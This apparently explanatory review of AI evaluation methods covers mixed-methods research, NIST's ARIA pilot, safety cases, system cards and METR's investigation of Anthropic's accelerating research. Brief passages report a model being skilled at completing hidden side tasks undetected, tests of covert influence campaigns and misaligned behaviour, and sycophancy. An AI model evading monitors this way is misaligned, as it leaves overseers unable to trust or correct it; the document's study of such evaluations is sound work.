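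The burden on participants is a more serious objection. Red teaming can mean looking at disturbing pictures for weeks. Rastogi and colleagues warned students about this and let them leave at any time, but they budgeted for a counsellor only in Punjab, where about 39% of the students used the service. That suggests a substantial need, although some students may have gone about other problems. Nobody knows how many students at the other three universities would have used a counsellor.

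*Whose Knowledge Counts?* notes that participatory design can harm marginalised communities. People may have to relive bad experiences for an audience that then changes nothing. *Queering the Audits* concludes that audits work best when they lead to concrete demands for change. Before recruiting anyone, an organisation could name the person who must respond to the findings and set a deadline, which would take little effort.

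### Interviews and coding by language models

Language models can now do some of the reading and even the interviewing. Rastogi and colleagues used them in two ways and checked each very differently. In one, a model searched more than 20,000 prompts for culturally specific terms. The researchers labelled a random sample by hand, used part of it to improve the model's instructions and tested the result on 93 other prompts. The model was 99% accurate, which corresponds to one mistake. This is a good result, but the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. If the 93 prompts were spread evenly over the four regions, each region had only about 23, too few to rule out a weakness in one of its languages.

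In the other study, a model sorted the students' free-text comments into 60 clusters for each location, with up to ten prompts in each. Two researchers then coded the clusters independently. They read the contents and ignored the model's labels, so the model did not name the harms for them. But they read only what the model had selected. Students in Punjab commented on about 1,480 submissions, and the 60 clusters could hold at most 600 prompts. An unusual comment that fitted no cluster might never have reached a human coder, and unusual comments are the main reason for asking open questions. The researchers could check for this by reading a random sample of the comments the model left out.

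In December 2025, Anthropic published the results of interviews that its model Claude conducted with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. Human researchers reviewed the interview plan, Claude chose its own follow-up questions during conversations of roughly 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers analysed the transcripts with a model's help. About two thirds of the general workforce group said AI mostly helped them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. Anthropic's earlier analysis of real Claude conversations had found a nearly even split between the two.

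The discrepancy between the interviews and the logs may have arisen because people described their use of Claude flatteringly, or because they revised its work after the chat ended, which the logs would not show. The two datasets also covered different people. The discrepancy became visible only when the interviews were compared with the logs, which could not explain it on their own. A researcher could narrow down the explanations by asking volunteers to go through their own recent conversations during an interview.

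A model can interview far more people than a human team could, and some people may tell it things they would hide from a person. Others may say less because they know an AI company will read their answers. A model that tends to agree with people might encourage whatever view a participant expresses first. Researchers could test these possibilities by randomly assigning participants to a human or a model interviewer and comparing what the two groups disclose. They could also have someone read a sample of the model's follow-up questions and mark the leading ones. Anthropic released the transcripts, so outsiders can check for leading questions and recode the answers themselves.

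Large samples do not remove coding errors. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 interviews describe a certain harm, and that a model detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 450 real cases and 475 false ones, for an apparent rate of 9.25%, and interviewing more people will not bring that figure down. If humans have coded a random sample and measured both error rates, they can correct it:

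true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5%. The correction is only as accurate as the human coding it relies on. It also needs separate error rates for each group the researchers want to compare, because a model that misses more complaints in Hausa than in English would make Hausa speakers look more satisfied than they are.

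## How can the two kinds of evidence be combined in one decision?

An organisation that has run a benchmark, a trial and a set of interviews still has to make one decision about releasing the system, and Weidinger and colleagues give no rule for weighing such results. In a mixed-methods study, researchers make that decision easier by planning in advance the order of the work and how the numbers and the interpretations will inform each other.

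### Interviews before, after or alongside the numbers

Researchers who don't yet know what to measure start with qualitative work. They talk to users or probe the system until they find a problem, then build a test that measures how often it occurs. Textbooks call this an exploratory sequential design. OpenAI did something similar, though unplanned, when it added tests for sycophancy after people had noticed the problem in conversation. The interviews determine what the test covers, so the test will miss any harm that nobody mentioned. The test also needs new participants, because if the 20 users who inspired a questionnaire also fill it in, they will mostly repeat themselves.

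Researchers who cannot explain a quantitative result can follow it with qualitative work, an approach called an explanatory sequential design. In their medical trial, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations to find out why accurate models had not helped people. Researchers can also use the quantitative results to choose whom to interview, including some people who failed and, for comparison, some who succeeded. However, a researcher who already knows the result can nearly always find a transcript that seems to explain it. One safeguard is to use the explanation to make a prediction and then test it. If people failed because they left out symptoms, a chatbot that asks about those symptoms should lead to better decisions, and a second trial can check whether it does.

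In a convergent design, two teams study the same question at the same time and compare their findings at the end. This is triangulation planned in advance, so that each team's findings can be checked against the other's. If the findings disagree, one team may be wrong, or the teams may have measured different things, as with Anthropic's interviews and chat logs. The teams can make a disagreement easier to interpret by writing down beforehand what each method should show if the system is harmful. A convergent study can be quick, but neither team can use the other's findings to ask better questions.

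### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US standards agency NIST has tried a largely convergent design on working products in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels: model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to stress-test an application, and field testing to see how people use it in ordinary circumstances. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

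The pilot used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. In one task, an application had to discuss a television series without spoiling the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information (NIST, 2025). A meal-planning task stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and a travel-planning task stood in for the risk of confident falsehoods. An application broke the rules if it revealed protected information or held back permitted information, so it could not pass by refusing everything. The substitutes spared testers from disturbing material, but the pilot did not check whether an application that withholds spoilers would also withhold instructions for a weapon.

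Testers filled in questionnaires about their own sessions, and seven trained annotators labelled 508 conversations. When asked whether an application had broken a rule, the annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. Violations made up 29% of the yes-or-no answers, compared with 18% in a smaller set of labels that NIST calls calibrated.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combines these results in a "measurement tree". Individual answers form the bottom level, each level above summarises the one below, and the top is a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The designers choose how to summarise at each step, and their choice affects the score. For example, four readings of 1, 3, 2 and 2, grouped in pairs, produce a final score of 2 if the designers average at every step and 3 if they take the maximum. NIST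 used averages and medians at the lower levels, but used the worst score from the three kinds of testing as the overall score.

| Risk score | Travel planner | TV summaries | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each describes a different application doing a different task. The scores also have no margins of error.

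The meal planner's overall score comes entirely from scripted prompts, such as a request for a barbecue recipe for someone with coeliac disease. Field testers, who planned meals around their own preferences, were much happier, and their answers put the risk at only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults the annotators saw, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use.

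In the published scores, annotators' answers to the same five questions average 6.30 for the scripted conversations but about 2.84 for the field tests. Most of the gap remains when annotators do all the judging, so inattentive users are probably not the main cause. But the samples are small, and we can't tell from the scores whether the prompts were unrealistic or the model really was worse at answering them.

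The scores for superfluous information may also be unreliable. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Different applications are unlikely to match so closely by chance, and the category rests on 65 annotations by two people. The scores probably reflect how NIST calculated them more than how the applications behaved, although Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous content among the recurring risks. Readers can notice the matching scores only because NIST published the lower branches of the tree as well as the overall scores.

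ARIA has shown that a public body can collect all this evidence and combine it in a form that outsiders can inspect. Its pilot did not end in a decision, so whether the combined evidence leads to better decisions remains untested there. The programme does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In August 2026, NIST released a draft of a more general method, described in its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), that organisations could use to design their own assessments in four stages. It published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations the following month.

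### CIRCLE and context specification

In the ARIA pilot, NIST decided which questionnaire items and annotations to use as measures of validity only after testing ended. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes starting with what people want to know about a system in their own setting. The paper illustrates the method's six stages with a chatbot for schools.

| Stage | In the school example | Output |
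|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | School leaders, teachers and communities describe their concerns, such as people deferring to the chatbot | Context brief |
| Identify | Evaluators define "over-reliance" and design scenarios in which they could observe it | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Teachers with different levels of experience try the chatbot | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Evaluators set transcripts and classroom behaviour beside the results of automated tests | Findings report |
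| Learn | Participants and others with a stake discuss what the findings mean for them | Insights brief |
| Extend | Schools track reliance and learning over time | Monitoring plan |

In CIRCLE, evaluators first use qualitative work to choose the construct, then collect both kinds of evidence in parallel. Because both address the same construct, a disagreement between them is easier to interpret. One proposed indicator of over-reliance is how often a teacher reviews quizzes the chatbot has written. A drop could mean that the teacher has become careless, or that the teacher has checked 50 quizzes and found nothing wrong, so an evaluator would have to ask the teacher why. Schwartz and colleagues don't say which evidence should prevail if the transcripts look worrying and the automated tests look fine.

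CIRCLE is still a proposal, and the school is an illustrative example rather than a trial. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the process is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many individual teams may lack the resources for it.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes the first stage, which takes little enough effort to try separately. Evaluators collect documents and logs, and interview the people who will choose, use, oversee or be affected by a system. A language model can summarise the documents, but evaluators usually have to talk to staff to learn about time pressure and unofficial workarounds. They then write a brief, without scores or a verdict, that names the constructs, describes how the system might affect each one, and separates questions that a computer test could answer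 from those that require observation at work.

In the paper's hypothetical example, a railway company uses software to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. The company wants to know whether its recruiters will rely too much on the ranking, perhaps accepting the top names because they are short of time. It cannot learn this by testing the software alone. Evaluators would have to count how often recruiters override the ranking, and according to the brief, it is unclear whether anyone records this.

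Holmes and colleagues recommend including people who may be affected, but the sample brief lists recruiters, a hiring manager and an operations representative as stakeholders, and not the applicants. The sample is short, but it shows how easily a process run by an employer can leave out the people with the least power over it. No one has yet tried the method in a real deployment.

### Safety cases

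A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It begins with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it. Each of these needs evidence and an explanation of why that evidence supports it. The case also includes its assumptions and responses to possible objections (called defeaters). The evidence can be of any kind, from interviews to a probabilistic risk assessment. Usually the organisation responsible for the system writes the case, and a regulator or independent reviewer accepts it, rejects it or attaches conditions.

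For example, a developer might argue that a medical chatbot is safe for adults with minor symptoms because its advice is accurate, users understand and act on it, and staff will notice mistakes. A benchmark could support the first claim, but a reviewer could cite Bean and colleagues' trial to object to the second. A higher benchmark score would not answer that objection, because it would support only the first claim and the argument needs all three.

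Industries such as nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have long used safety cases, but the format does not guarantee careful thinking. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that a plane with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. AI developers, some of whom now face official demands for safety cases, could make the same mistake by assuming that a model is safe because it has been popular for a year.

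### A chatbot for welfare benefits

In a hypothetical case, a city council wants to offer residents a chatbot that advises on welfare benefits. The chatbot answers 96% of 500 test questions correctly, give or take about 1.7 percentage points. In a trial with 200 people per group, participants read about someone's circumstances and decide what that person should do, such as apply for a benefit. Of those with the chatbot, 61% choose the right action, compared with 58% of controls, who use the council's existing website. The 3-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +13.

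Researchers then interview 24 of the chatbot's users, including 16 who chose the wrong action. Half of the 24 took the chatbot's cautious answer, that the person "may qualify, depending on savings", as a polite no.

The council can conclude from the benchmark that the chatbot answers about 24 in 25 questions of this sort correctly, but not that residents will claim what they are owed. The council should also read the 20 wrong answers. If 12 of them were among 60 questions about disability benefits, accuracy on that subject would be only 80%, and the council could leave the subject out of the first release.

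The chatbot may still make a difference that the trial was too small to detect. For 100,000 users a year, the confidence interval runs from about 7,000 fewer right decisions to 13,000 more. With 200 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same probability would take about 4,200 people per group.

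The interviews show that some people misread cautious answers, which may explain why an accurate chatbot did not help more. They do not show how common this is, because the researchers chose mostly people who had made mistakes.

The council can connect these results by reading the transcripts of all 200 chatbot sessions. Suppose 70 people received a cautious answer and 35 of them (50%) chose the right action, compared with 87 of the other 130 (67%). This would fit the explanation from the interviews, but the cases that made the chatbot cautious may also have been harder. An experiment could separate the two explanations.

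The council therefore rewrites the cautious answers so that each ends with a clear next step, such as "You may qualify. Apply, and we will check your savings." To test the change, it randomly assigns new participants to the old or the new wording, using only cases that trigger a cautious answer. If the new wording raises the success rate in those cases from 50% to 67%, about 130 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting it. Across all cases, the same change would raise the success rate only from 61% to 67%, which would take about 1,000 people per group to detect. The council can run the smaller experiment because the interviews identified which cases to test.

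Clearer wording could also do harm by encouraging people to apply for benefits they cannot get. The council should repeat the 500 questions, add more about people who do not qualify, and score whether each answer states the right next step. It should also interview a few new users, including people who read English with difficulty, in case they misunderstand the new wording in some other way. If the revised chatbot passes, the council can compare it with the website again. Detecting a rise from 58% to 67% would require about 450 people per group.

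Some harms, such as one user in 1,000 missing an appeal deadline, would still be too rare to find in advance. After release, the council could ask a random sample of users a few weeks later what they did. It could also track rejected applications, complaints and conversations that end straight after a cautious answer, and compare application figures with those from before release. Whenever benefit rules change, it should update the test questions and run them again.

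### Rules for conflicting evidence

If the council had to decide on the first set of results, before changing the wording, it could average everything into a single score. The benchmark could count as 96, the trial as 61 and the interviews as 50, because half of the interviewees understood the cautious answers. The average is 69, but nobody can say whether that is good enough, because the three figures measure different things. A three-point gain on the benchmark would also cancel out a three-point loss in the trial, even though that loss would mean 3,000 more wrong decisions a year.

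Averaging causes few false alarms because one bad result rarely changes the total much, but for the same reason it misses harms that appear in only one kind of evidence. If NIST had averaged the three levels of testing, the meal planner's risk score would have been 4.16 instead of 6.30. The lower score would have been an improvement if the scripted prompts were unrealistic, but it could have hidden a serious danger if those prompts had revealed a problem for people with allergies. Averaging is more suitable for comparing drafts during development, when choosing the wrong one does little harm.

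Another rule is to require a pass on every layer. This catches more harm but also blocks more harmless systems. Suppose a harmless system has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests. It would pass all three 73% of the time (0.9³), so the rule would block 27% of harmless systems. A harmful system with a 30% chance of passing each test would pass all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if only one test can detect the harm, and the system has the same 90% chance as a harmless one of passing each of the other two, it would pass all three 24% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3).

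The results also depend on what counts as a pass. Suppose the council runs a trial with 200 people per group. If it required a statistically significant benefit, it would have about a 54% chance of rejecting a chatbot that truly raised the share of right decisions from 58% to 67%. Residents would then lose useful help because the trial was too small. If it required only that the trial show no significant harm, it would have about a 71% chance of accepting a chatbot that truly lowered the share from 58% to 51%. A requirement to pass every test is therefore strict only if the tests are large enough to detect the harms that matter.

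A council could also let a qualitative warning stop a release even if the numbers look good. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would be willing to do this. Under this rule, the interviews about the benefits chatbot would be enough to stop its release, which seems right, since the fix is easy and the website still works in the meantime.

The downside of such a veto depends on how often testers object to harmless systems. Suppose that 10 of 100 planned releases are harmful, and that testers object to 8 of these and to 27 of the other 90. The veto then prevents 8 harmful releases and causes 27 needless delays, so it is justified if preventing one harmful release matters more than avoiding about 3.4 delays (27 / 8). That condition is easy to meet if a delay means another week of testing, but not if the release fixes a serious security flaw. Testers would still miss two harmful systems,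 and they may be unable to detect some harms, such as the lower accuracy of Robot Laura's hospital warnings about young women.

An organisation can reduce false alarms by asking testers to describe the fault and attach examples, and by having a second person try to reproduce it. The organisation should not require proof of how common the fault is before pausing, because interviews and spot checks can rarely provide that. The pause can end when the developer fixes the fault or gives good reasons to think it is minor.

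The last option is to set out the argument openly, as in a safety case. For the benefits chatbot, the council would have to claim that answers are accurate, that residents understand them, and that using the chatbot leaves residents no worse off than using the website. The benchmark mostly supports the first claim, the interviews count against the second, and the trial leaves the third open. The argument for waiting is strong while the website is available. If the council were about to close its only advice service, waiting might leave some residents with no help at all, and a limited release with staff checking the cautious answers could be better.

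Unlike a fixed formula, an open argument can take such circumstances into account, but the harm from errors depends heavily on who writes and judges the argument. Cautious reviewers may keep asking for more evidence while residents go without help. A developer eager to launch may explain away a real warning, as OpenAI arguably did with its testers' doubts. Publishing the argument, including objections from people who disagreed with the decision, at least lets others challenge it and check later who was right.

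The council could reasonably combine the last two rules. It would agree on a short list of faults that stop a release, such as telling people to ignore an appeal deadline, and argue openly about everything else. It should settle on this rule before it sees the results. On the same evidence, the chatbot would be released under an average with a pass mark of 65 but stopped under a qualitative veto, so an official who chose the rule afterwards could also choose the outcome.

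## What do developers and regulators do in practice?

Unlike the council in the benefits example, which could read all of its own evidence, people outside an AI company usually see only what the company publishes, most often in a system card, a report on testing released with a new model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines how much developers disclose about their models' social impacts and how much outside researchers add.

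### What developers disclose and what outsiders add

Reuel's team collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of these later sources. The team looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each topic from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with too little detail about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail for a reader to make sense of the result.

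Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but the real gap is probably smaller. The team must have scored each outside paper only on the topics it addressed, because few papers on bias also cover electricity use and the average would otherwise be lower. A developer's report, however, scored 0 for every topic it skipped. The team also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from outsiders, but counted developers' blog posts and press releases.

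Outsiders often did the most thorough work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can test if they have access to a model. They could do much less on energy or labour, because developers hold the records. Only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8%) covered data and moderation labour. One interviewee said that some companies that rent out computing power won't even disclose a data centre's zip code, which an outsider would need to estimate its environmental impact.

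Reporting has also become thinner. The annual averages below follow from the quarterly scores that Reuel and colleagues published.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Some of this decline could come from new developers who never reported much, but individual companies also cut back. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release. The trend for bias is less certain than the one for environmental costs because its average jumped from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter studied, which included only 11 models.

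Interviews with ten people at AI developers suggest that omissions in reporting are often deliberate. One interviewee said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Another said that their company plays down bias in the current political climate, and that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are. But developers used to report environmental costs, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the decline in that reporting.

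The scores measure how much detail a report contains, so a thorough account of a bad benchmark would get a 3. Reuel and colleagues also left out effects on users and society, so a developer could get full marks on all seven topics without studying users.

### Five conclusions about one model

System cards also explain why a developer considers a model safe enough to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model, the second with looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic judges catastrophic risks against thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. It used scores in reaching every conclusion below, but few of those conclusions rested on scores alone.

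| Question about the model | Test scores | Judgement or argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon? | Above the warning level on most of the automated virology tests | Experts rated how much it helped them | Assume that it could, and add safeguards |
| Could it replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one? | Biological design tasks | Experts described its weaknesses | No, with some uncertainty |
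| Could it dramatically speed up AI research? | An index of benchmark scores and other internal measures | Anthropic compared it with its own researchers | No |
| Could it run a covert influence campaign? | Within the range that signals concern | Anthropic doubted the test | Inconclusive |
| Could its own misbehaviour lead to catastrophe? | An automated audit in simulated scenarios | A long argument based on monitoring, past models and safeguards | Low risk |

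The first conclusion did not need precise evidence because Anthropic had already assumed that earlier models could help with known weapons. Assuming the same of a stronger model meant keeping existing protections. On the second question, a mistake in either direction would have serious consequences, and Anthropic relied mainly on experts. The experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, overstated what its designs could do, and made errors that only a specialist would catch.

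The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists gave the model a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable specialist), and a third gave it a 0. The chemists' median is 3 and their mean is 2, so with a panel this small, the summary depends on which average the developer reports. Anthropic plotted each rating as a dot, which at least lets readers see the spread.

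Another exercise counts modestly against Anthropic's conclusion, since the threshold is about replacing rare experts. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with someone skilled in using language models, and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that non-specialists with the model had largely closed the gap with specialists in this scenario. The evidence is limited because there were only five teams, the task was defensive, and matching a specialist with a PhD is much easier than matching the world-leading experts whom the threshold concerns.

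Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about new weapons, largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had also started from the premise that the model was no more capable overall than one already on the market.

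Comparing each new model with the last saves a lot of work, and it makes sense to test a model less if it adds little. But small increases in capability can add up. After five successive models, each 10% more capable than the last, the total increase is 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), although no single comparison would look alarming. Checking each model against the original list of weaknesses, as Anthropic did to some extent with Opus 5.5, is a partial safeguard.

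### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. A test for dangerous capabilities can stop being useful well before that. Anthropic's warning level on the Virology Capabilities Test is 0.221, the average score of human experts, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Several models have now exceeded the warning level, so exceeding it doesn't show whether the latest model is more dangerous than the one before.

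Anthropic does not consider small differences between scores on this test meaningful. When it updated its version of the test, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic has also warned against reading too much into ordinary capability scores, saying that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are closer in actual use than their benchmark results suggest, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表* (2026).

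Developers can write harder tests, but this takes time and would not help for some risks. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. The scoring can pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and fail some that might, and a harder version scored the same way would have the same fault.

The influence campaign test appeared to be saturated, and it used simulated targets instead of people. Anthropic was right to call the result inconclusive, but it could have gathered better evidence. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that researchers can study such questions with real people while a model is still current, although the experiments did not test covert campaigns.

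### Asking the staff

Anthropic's thresholds for AI research are awkward to measure because the people best placed to judge whether a model can do an Anthropic researcher's job are Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a survey of internal users among its tests of autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the formal tests for the next model could no longer rule out the company's next risk level for autonomous research, and that Anthropic went ahead on the basis of a staff survey. This alarmed him, though he thought the release itself was reasonable and other developers' procedures were worse. In July he complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

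A staff survey is real evidence because the respondents use the model every day on the work in question, but their employer wants to release the model, and they may not have thought hard about their answers.

Later polls show that such answers can be a poor measure of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. Staff who used the company's best unreleased model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the informal polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed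 up the whole company to the same degree.

Both figures could be right. Suppose half of a model's development time is spent waiting for experiments and training runs. If everything else became 12 times faster, development would take 54% as long as before (0.5 + 0.5/12), so the company would develop models only 1.8 times as fast. The change between polls may be more useful than the level of either. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half the gain. If staff exaggerate by the same factor each time, the doubling is still informative, but nobody knows whether they do.

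### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave two reasons for its conclusion about AI research: the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, and Anthropic had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. It repeated both points for Opus 5.5 on 22 September and added that outside testing was consistent with this.

METR's investigation, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, Infobae reports. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company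 had already crossed its threshold.

Informed people could still disagree about whether the numerical threshold had been met. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the threshold. At the ends of METR's range, the figure would be about 1.2 or 2.6. Someone also has to decide how long an acceleration must last to count as sustained. METR's data also included unreleased models newer than Opus 5.5, so Anthropic's statement may have been correct when it made it. Under the policy, Anthropic settles the disagreement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report on where the company stands.

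Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment published in August, includes updated thresholds for AI research and for new weapons. Revising a poor threshold is sensible, but when the company does so as its models approach that threshold, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change corrects a flaw or merely suits the company.

### Judgement, and how to check it

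The best argument for relying on judgement is that no benchmark can validly answer some of these questions, such as whether a model could replace a world-leading weapons scientist. A company that insisted on a score would end up using a bad one. Experts can also explain what they saw, and an observation like "It proposes the same design however you prompt it" gives a reviewer a specific claim to test, which a score of 0.58 doesn't.

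But the developer picks the experts, weighs their views and profits from the release. It can also fit its judgement to almost any result. It can blame an unfavourable score on a flaw in the test, sometimes correctly, as with the DNA test, but a reader cannot easily tell whether it is right without seeing the outputs. Anthropic could make its judgement easier to check by stating in advance what would change it. It comes close by noting that no expert has yet rated a model at the level of a world-leading expert, but it would also have to say what it will do when one does.

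The August report shows another way to constrain judgement. Its section on misaligned behaviour sets out eight numbered claims, much as a safety case would. The first is that the models covered are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without being noticed. When Mythos 5.1 turned out to be among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, readers could see which claim this weakened. Anthropic argued that the risk was no higher than in its August assessment, which had already raised it from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers who find that unconvincing know what to dispute. The report also contains a review by Claude, which can catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

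### What the cards contain about users and society

The Mythos 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages. It includes tests on child safety, suicide, eating disorders, elections and political bias, and still uses BBQ, a bias test whose scores Desai and colleagues found to correlate with reasoning ability. These tests examine the model's replies, while the main studies with human participants concern weapons. The contents list has no chapter on the model's effects on ordinary users, jobs or the environment, though it has a 27-page chapter on the model's welfare. One paragraph covers the people who label data. It mentions wellness standards but gives no results, and would probably score 1 on Reuel's scale.

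For its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI ran a test that is closer to ordinary use. It took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the replies that contained disallowed content. This is a good way to estimate how often a problem would occur in practice. But because users never saw the new replies, the test can't show how they would have responded, and the rest of each conversation still reflects the earlier model's behavior. OpenAI also warns that the mix of conversations changes over time.

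As with GPT-5, OpenAI investigated the cause of a poor score. The apparent problem came from requests to translate text containing disallowed material, and OpenAI's policy permits such translations.

### What official texts ask for

Developers write these documents partly for regulators. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a California transparency law. The EU code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and deals mainly with four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

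The code requires some qualitative work and allows the rest. Signatories must evaluate their models with methods that suit the risk, and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A signatory that ran only fixed benchmarks would therefore not meet this requirement. The code lists benchmarks, red teaming and trials of how much a model helps people as examples of methods to choose from. Signatories must also gather information that does not come from the model. They can do this through expert interviews, surveys and consultation with communities, but the options also include reviewing the literature and past incidents.

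Signatories then have to estimate, as a number or a verbal rating such as "moderate", how likely and how severe the harm would be. Most of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed cannot show this. For the four main dangers, however, the levels that determine whether a risk is acceptable must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities. Anthropic's experience with AI research suggests that this requirement is hard to meet. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

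NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is broader and voluntary. Its "Measure" function, one of four, allows quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods, so an organisation can use mostly numbers. Even then, it should document any risks that it cannot or will not measure, consult users and affected communities where its own risk tolerance calls for it, and give people a way to report problems. Documenting unmeasured risks would be a real change for many system cards. A sentence stating that nobody had measured a model's effect on users' decisions would be easy to add, and would keep readers from assuming that the model is safe in that respect.

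Neither text says what to do when interviews and scores conflict. Regulators leave that to the developer, as Weidinger and colleagues did.

### Who gets to see the evidence

Outside testing varies greatly in depth. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR among the organisations that tested the model before release, but does not describe the terms or scope of METR's testing. METR (2026) reports that it worked under an unpaid agreement, had ten business days of access through the same kind of interface that software developers use, and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR also states that it did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold or assess whether the model was aligned.

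The autumn investigation went much further. METR saw results for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. This access allowed METR to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing, which testing a finished model could not have shown. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. METR could say that material was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

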